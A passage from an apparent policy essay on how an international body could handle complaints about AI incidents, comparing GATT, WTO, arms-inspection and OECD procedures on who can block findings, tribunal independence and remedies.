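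A filter should check whether there is some evidence of an incident, whether anything links it to the developer, and whether the complainant was affected. The complainant's motive should not matter. Governments used GATT to help their own exporters, and most of their complaints that went to a ruling were still good ones. The standard of proof has to be low at this stage because the developer holds most of the evidence. On the day Albanese announced the breach, a strict screener might have looked at the portal's archived code and rejected Australia's complaint. Under a low standard, OpenAI's email would have been enough to let it through.

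The right to complain also need not include the right to see the evidence. A victim could take part in the case and see the records through its lawyers. A competitor, or a state that had suffered no harm, could submit what it knew and learn the outcome when the public did. This would remove much of the reward for a tactical complaint, though a competitor could still gain from the publicity by announcing its complaint. To reduce that gain, the body could publish its reasons whenever it rejected a complaint that the complainant had made public.

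## Should findings be binding, and should anyone be able to block them?

To settle a complaint like Australia's, an international body would have to make four decisions: whether to open the case, what happened, whether to adopt a finding against the respondent, and what remedy to impose. A respondent that can block one of these decisions may not need to block the others. Negotiators can set a different rule for each decision, and most existing systems are stricter at some stages than at others.

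### Where a case can stop

The table shows who can stop a case at each stage.

| System | Opening the case | Finding the facts | Adopting the finding | Imposing a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT before 1989 | The respondent | The respondent, by refusing to agree on panellists | The respondent | The respondent |
| WTO as designed | All members together | Nobody, though a party may withhold records | All members together | All members together |
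| Chemical weapons inspections | 31 of 41 Council members | Nobody, though the inspected state can cover unrelated secrets | 14 of 41 Council members, by withholding their votes | For a suspension, more than a third of the members voting |
| OECD contact points | Only the contact point | The company, by withholding records | Only the contact point | There is no remedy to block |

Since December 2019, a government that loses a WTO dispute has been able to block both the adoption of the panel's report and the authorization of retaliation by appealing, unless both sides belong to the interim appeal arrangement.

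A veto at the start of a case does the most damage because it keeps everyone from learning what happened. When a government blocks only the remedy, the finding against it is already public, and its critics can use the report. If the home states of large developers insist on a veto, the other members should allow it only at the end of the process. Respondents would probably use it often, as they did under GATT after 1989, but victims and regulators would at least have the facts.

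A company can block fact-finding without a vote by withholding its records, so even a body that only gives advice needs a binding power to demand evidence.

Real systems occupy all four combinations of legal force and blockability:

| | One party can block it | No party can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | GATT panel reports, most WTO panel reports since 2019, and findings against the United States or China under MIRI's November 2025 draft | EU fines, Seabed Disputes Chamber judgments, the Trail award, and arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord |
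| Not binding | Proposals for a friendly settlement under the Council of Europe's AI treaty | OECD contact point findings and advisory opinions of international courts |

Binding findings that no one can formally block may still be weak against powerful states. *The Politics of WTO Dispute Settlement*, written when the WTO's appeal system still worked, argues that governments often avoided bringing cases if they expected the respondent to defy the ruling, and that the appeal judges bent the rules for powerful respondents. An AI tribunal with no formal veto could have the same problems with the United States or China.

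### How many friends a respondent needs

The voting rules are easier to compare if one counts how many members a respondent needs on its side to stop a decision.

| Decision | Rule | Needed to stop it | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a GATT report | No member objects | 1 of 128 (membership in 1994) | Under 1% |
| Finding a chemical weapons violation | 28 of 41 vote in favour | 14 withheld votes | 34% |
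| EU data protection ruling, at first | 18 of 27 vote in favour | 10 withheld votes | 37% |
| Allowing a nuclear test inspection | 30 of 51 vote in favour | 22 withheld votes | 43% |
| EU data protection ruling, after the deadline | 14 of 27 vote in favour | 14 withheld votes | 52% |
| Stopping a chemical weapons inspection | 31 of 41 vote against | 31 votes | 76% |
| Rejecting a WTO report | Every member agrees | 166 of 166, including the complainant | 100% |

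A test-ban inspection needs votes from 30 of the 51 members, so blocking one requires 22 members to withhold their votes. They can do this by abstaining or being absent, which is a much smaller favour to ask than the open votes needed to stop a chemical weapons inspection.

Suppose a respondent sits on each body and has 20 reliable supporters there. Under GATT it could block a finding without them. On the chemical weapons council, they could easily help it block a finding that it had used such weapons, but not an inspection. On the test-ban council, blocking an inspection would take 22 withheld votes, and the respondent and its supporters would have only 21. At the WTO its supporters would be no use. Because the same 20 supporters can be decisive or irrelevant depending on the voting rule, a government negotiating an AI treaty should count its likely supporters before it argues about principles.

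### Do judges do better when governments control them?

Governments can also influence a case by choosing the judges. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), the American law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argue that this makes tribunals work better. They call a tribunal dependent if the disputing governments choose its members for that one case. Its members want governments to choose them again, so they look for a ruling that both sides can accept. Judges who serve fixed terms on courts with compulsory jurisdiction have less reason to look for such a ruling and may follow their own ideals. If they go too far, there is no world government to enforce or correct the ruling.

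To test this, they gave each tribunal one point for each of these five features it had: compulsory jurisdiction, no right to a judge of one's own nationality, a permanent body, fixed terms for judges, and a right for other states to intervene. They then rated each tribunal's effectiveness by how often governments used it and obeyed its rulings.

| Tribunal | Independence, out of 5 | Full compliance | Rating |
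|---|---|---|---|
| One-off arbitration | 0 | 44–94% | Effective |
| GATT panels | 0 | 38% | Effective |
| International Court of Justice, jurisdiction by special agreement or a particular treaty | 2 | 72% | Effective |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% | Ineffective |
| International Court of Justice, general compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% | Ineffective |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% | Effective, but excluded |
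| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% | Effective, but excluded |
| WTO | 5 | 66% | Effective, but set aside |

The result depends heavily on which tribunals the paper leaves out. It excludes the two European courts because Europe has a political community that the rest of the world lacks, and it sets aside the WTO as no better than GATT. The paper's full comparison also includes two older bodies that have no compliance figures and are rated ineffective. When all the tribunals are included, three of the four most independent were effective, compared with two of the three least independent.

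The compliance column also mixes different measures. The figures for GATT and the WTO appear to be the share of all complaints that ended in full concessions, including settlements. For rulings alone, respondents complied fully in 73% of 41 WTO cases from 1995 to 2000, compared with 54% of 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994. A statistical test could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference, but with so few cases, that doesn't show that the two systems performed equally well.

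Posner and Yoo's best evidence is how often governments used each system. The WTO received 34.7 complaints a year and GATT only 9.2, but the WTO had more members and covered more subjects. In GATT's last six years, governments filed 21.2 complaints a year. After adjusting for the number of pairs of members that could have a dispute, Posner and Yoo found no significant difference in the rate of complaints between those six years and the WTO's first nine.

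Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, whose earlier work on European courts was one of the study's targets, replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005) that the study omits 15 other tribunals, all independent by its own measure. They say that governments would hardly keep creating such courts if the courts did not serve their interests. They also cite a count of 18,277 cases that international tribunals had heard by 2002, including 14,946 in the last 13 years of the count.

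They also object to the choice of periods. GATT's last six years came after the 1989 reform that stopped respondents from blocking panels, so the comparison credits the dependent system with results from a period when it had become less dependent. Over GATT's whole history, the rate of full compliance with rulings was only 42%. High compliance may also just mean that a treaty's rules are easy to follow. A court that gets moderate compliance with demanding rules may change behaviour more than one that gets perfect compliance with easy ones.

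Helfer and Slaughter's data on new courts and rising caseloads show that governments and private parties use a system, but not that it changes anything. They admit that it was unclear whether the newer courts would be effective. The growth was also most striking at the two European courts, which their opponents consider special. Outside Europe, some of their figures support their opponents, since only 64 of 191 UN members had accepted the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

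Neither data set can show the effect of a tribunal's independence, because governments choose different tribunals for different disputes. They might send their hardest cases to the best court, which would then have a poor compliance record. Posner and Yoo acknowledge this problem and make only the weaker claim that nobody has shown independent tribunals to be more effective.

The theoretical argument is more useful for AI. Helfer and Slaughter think dependent tribunals may do as well as independent ones when a dispute concerns only two countries, but not when other countries have a stake. If two governments argue over a migratory fish, arbitrators who want to please both may let them catch too many, at everyone else's expense. Similarly, the United States and Australia might settle the Medicare case quietly while the same agents remained a danger to other countries. This is a good reason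 to prefer independent judges for AI, even though the statistics do not settle the question.

Helfer and Slaughter list several ways governments can still limit independent judges, including precise treaty language, budgets, reappointment and withdrawal. They knew of no independent tribunal that let one government block a ruling. The American blockade of the WTO's appeal court later had much the same effect as letting one government block rulings. This supports Posner and Yoo's warning about judges who displease powerful states, though most members wanted to keep the court. Opinio Juris' *Competition and Control* (2008), a later reply to Helfer, argues that international courts can produce sound and authoritative law only if the controls on them are effective.

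### When a home state would join

A government will join a complaints system only if it expects to gain more from others obeying findings than it loses from having to obey findings against itself. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the rule on blocking findings affects that choice.

Suppose a home state with large AI developers expects to lose ten cases a year. Five of the findings would cost it $4 million each to carry out, perhaps because they require developers to report incidents faster. The other five would cost $20 million each, perhaps because they require developers to delay a model. Each finding the home state carries out is worth $10 million to the other members. If the other members carry out every finding against them, the home state gains $100 million, at a cost to them of $50 million.

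| $ million a year | Binding | Blockable, and each block costs $6 million in reputation | Blockable, and each block costs $1 million in reputation | Binding, but the loser can pay for the harm instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state's gain from others | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Its cost of carrying out findings | 120 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Its cost of blocking or paying | 0 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| **Home state's net result** | **−20** | **+20** | **+20** | **+30** |
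| Others' gain from the home state | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Others' cost | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Others' net result** | **+50** | **+15** | **−15** | **+50** |

Under the binding rule, the home state would lose $20 million a year, so it stays out and the others don't get their $50 million. If it can block findings at a cost of $6 million each, it carries out the five cheap ones and blocks the five expensive ones. The others also block some findings, so the home state's gain falls to $70 million. But it now comes out ahead, so it joins, and the others are better off than if it had stayed out.

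The blockable rule stops working when blocking becomes too easy. If each block costs only $1 million, the home state blocks all ten findings. It still benefits from belonging, assuming weaker members keep obeying some findings because they fear its retaliation. The others pay $15 million a year and get nothing, so they would be better off if it left. The rule therefore depends on how embarrassing a veto is, which is a good argument for making the respondent explain any veto in public.

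The others could also bring the home state into the binding system by offering it something in return, such as market access. If that access were worth $25 million to the home state and cost the others the same amount, the home state would gain a net $5 million and the others would keep $25 million, which is more than they would get under either blockable rule. But the home state would do better under a blockable rule, so it would hold out for one if it thought the others might agree.

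In the last column, the home state carries out the cheap findings and pays $10 million for each expensive one, which is what the harm costs the others. Political scientist Peter Rosendorff makes a similar argument in *Stability and Rigidity* (2005), which models the WTO's procedure as a way for governments to suspend their obligations temporarily when they come under unexpected pressure at home. In the model, members cooperate somewhat less at any given time, but the system is less likely to break down completely.

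The WTO's penalty for breaking a rule is usually retaliation, which hurts the respondent without compensating the victim. A dispute system for AI would do better to require compensation, though a small country may be unable to make a large one pay, as Antigua's gambling case suggests. The American blockade of appeals is also a problem for Rosendorff's argument, because the United States already had the option of breaking a rule and accepting retaliation. It may have objected more to judges deciding what the rules meant than to the retaliation.

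Payment works only for harms that money can repair. It would be reasonable for the Medicare breach but terrible for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because no government should be able to buy permission to keep running that risk.

### Published findings without legal force

The easiest design to agree on would resemble an OECD National Contact Point with the power to demand records. Independent investigators would publish a non-binding report, which nobody could veto, on what happened and whether the developer and its home state had met agreed standards.

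A developer could carry on as before after a report, as some companies do after an OECD case, but others could still act on it. A government could refuse to buy from the developer, an insurer could raise its premiums, and a victim could use the facts in court if national law allowed it. Helfer and Slaughter cite a count of nearly 50 international bodies that review complaints and issue non-binding decisions. They argue that such bodies can be effective, especially when private parties can bring complaints, because people inside a country can use a ruling to press their government. A prompt public report would have been more useful in Australia's case than a binding judgment three years later.

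The power to demand records would still be hard to negotiate. Home states would want strong protection for trade secrets, and some might offer voluntary cooperation instead. The other members should reject that offer, because a developer that can withhold its records can effectively block a finding.

### Binding findings with an opt-out

Another design would make findings binding but let each government exclude certain subjects when it joined. Many governments exclude subjects this way when they accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. For example, the United States might exclude military AI but still accept cases about commercial AI agents that enter foreign computers.

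Governments would probably exclude the most important cases from the court's jurisdiction. A home state could call every frontier model a national security asset, leaving the court only minor cases, such as complaints about chatbots and billing. When governments can choose, many avoid courts altogether. By 2005 nearly 150 states had ratified the Law of the Sea convention, but only 24 had accepted its tribunal for general maritime disputes.

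The treaty could limit exclusions by listing which ones are permitted and making them expire after a few years unless the government renewed them. It could also make them reciprocal, so that a government that excluded its military AI could not complain about another country's. The United States and China would then each have to weigh an exclusion against the complaints they might want to bring against the other. Reciprocity would help Australia much less, because it has no frontier developer.

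The treaty should let nobody opt out of warning victims or preserving records. Both duties are fairly cheap to carry out, and it is easy to judge whether they have been met. For most other findings, a government could be allowed to pay instead of complying, as in the last column of the example.

A government can also opt out by leaving the treaty. Helfer and Slaughter expect governments to leave narrow treaties more readily than broad agreements like the WTO, where leaving would mean giving up the agreement's other benefits. A treaty that only set up a process for AI complaints would therefore be easy to leave. A government that had just lost a case would be more likely to stay if the treaty also gave members access to chips or markets.

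### Remedies that apply unless members vote them down

The most forceful design would impose a penalty automatically after a finding. For instance, members might have to stop buying the developer's new models unless enough of them voted within 30 days to cancel the restriction. The United States could not protect a developer with a single veto, and delaying the vote would leave the restriction in place.

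An automatic penalty based on a wrong finding could do great damage before anyone corrected the error. Even if the finding were correct, the penalty might hurt countries that depend on the developer. Their governments could vote against the penalty or ignore it, as Russia and China ignore the UN sanctions reimposed on Iran through snapback. The developer's home state might also leave if the harm from the penalty outweighed the benefits of membership.

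Several limits would reduce these risks. A neutral panel should have to find a violation before any restriction takes effect. The restriction could start small and grow each month, as the EU's tariffs did in the dispute over American tax breaks, and end once experts confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem. The treaty could also require 31 of 41 votes to cancel the restriction, the same threshold as for stopping a chemical weapons inspection. Twenty allies that depend on the respondent would be too few to cancel it, but members could still cancel a restriction that nearly all of them considered a mistake.

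If most members relied on the developer's models, they might still gather the 31 votes. Automatic remedies would therefore be most useful against smaller developers, or for narrow restrictions that leave users an easy substitute, such as keeping one company's agents off the open internet while its ordinary chatbot stays available.
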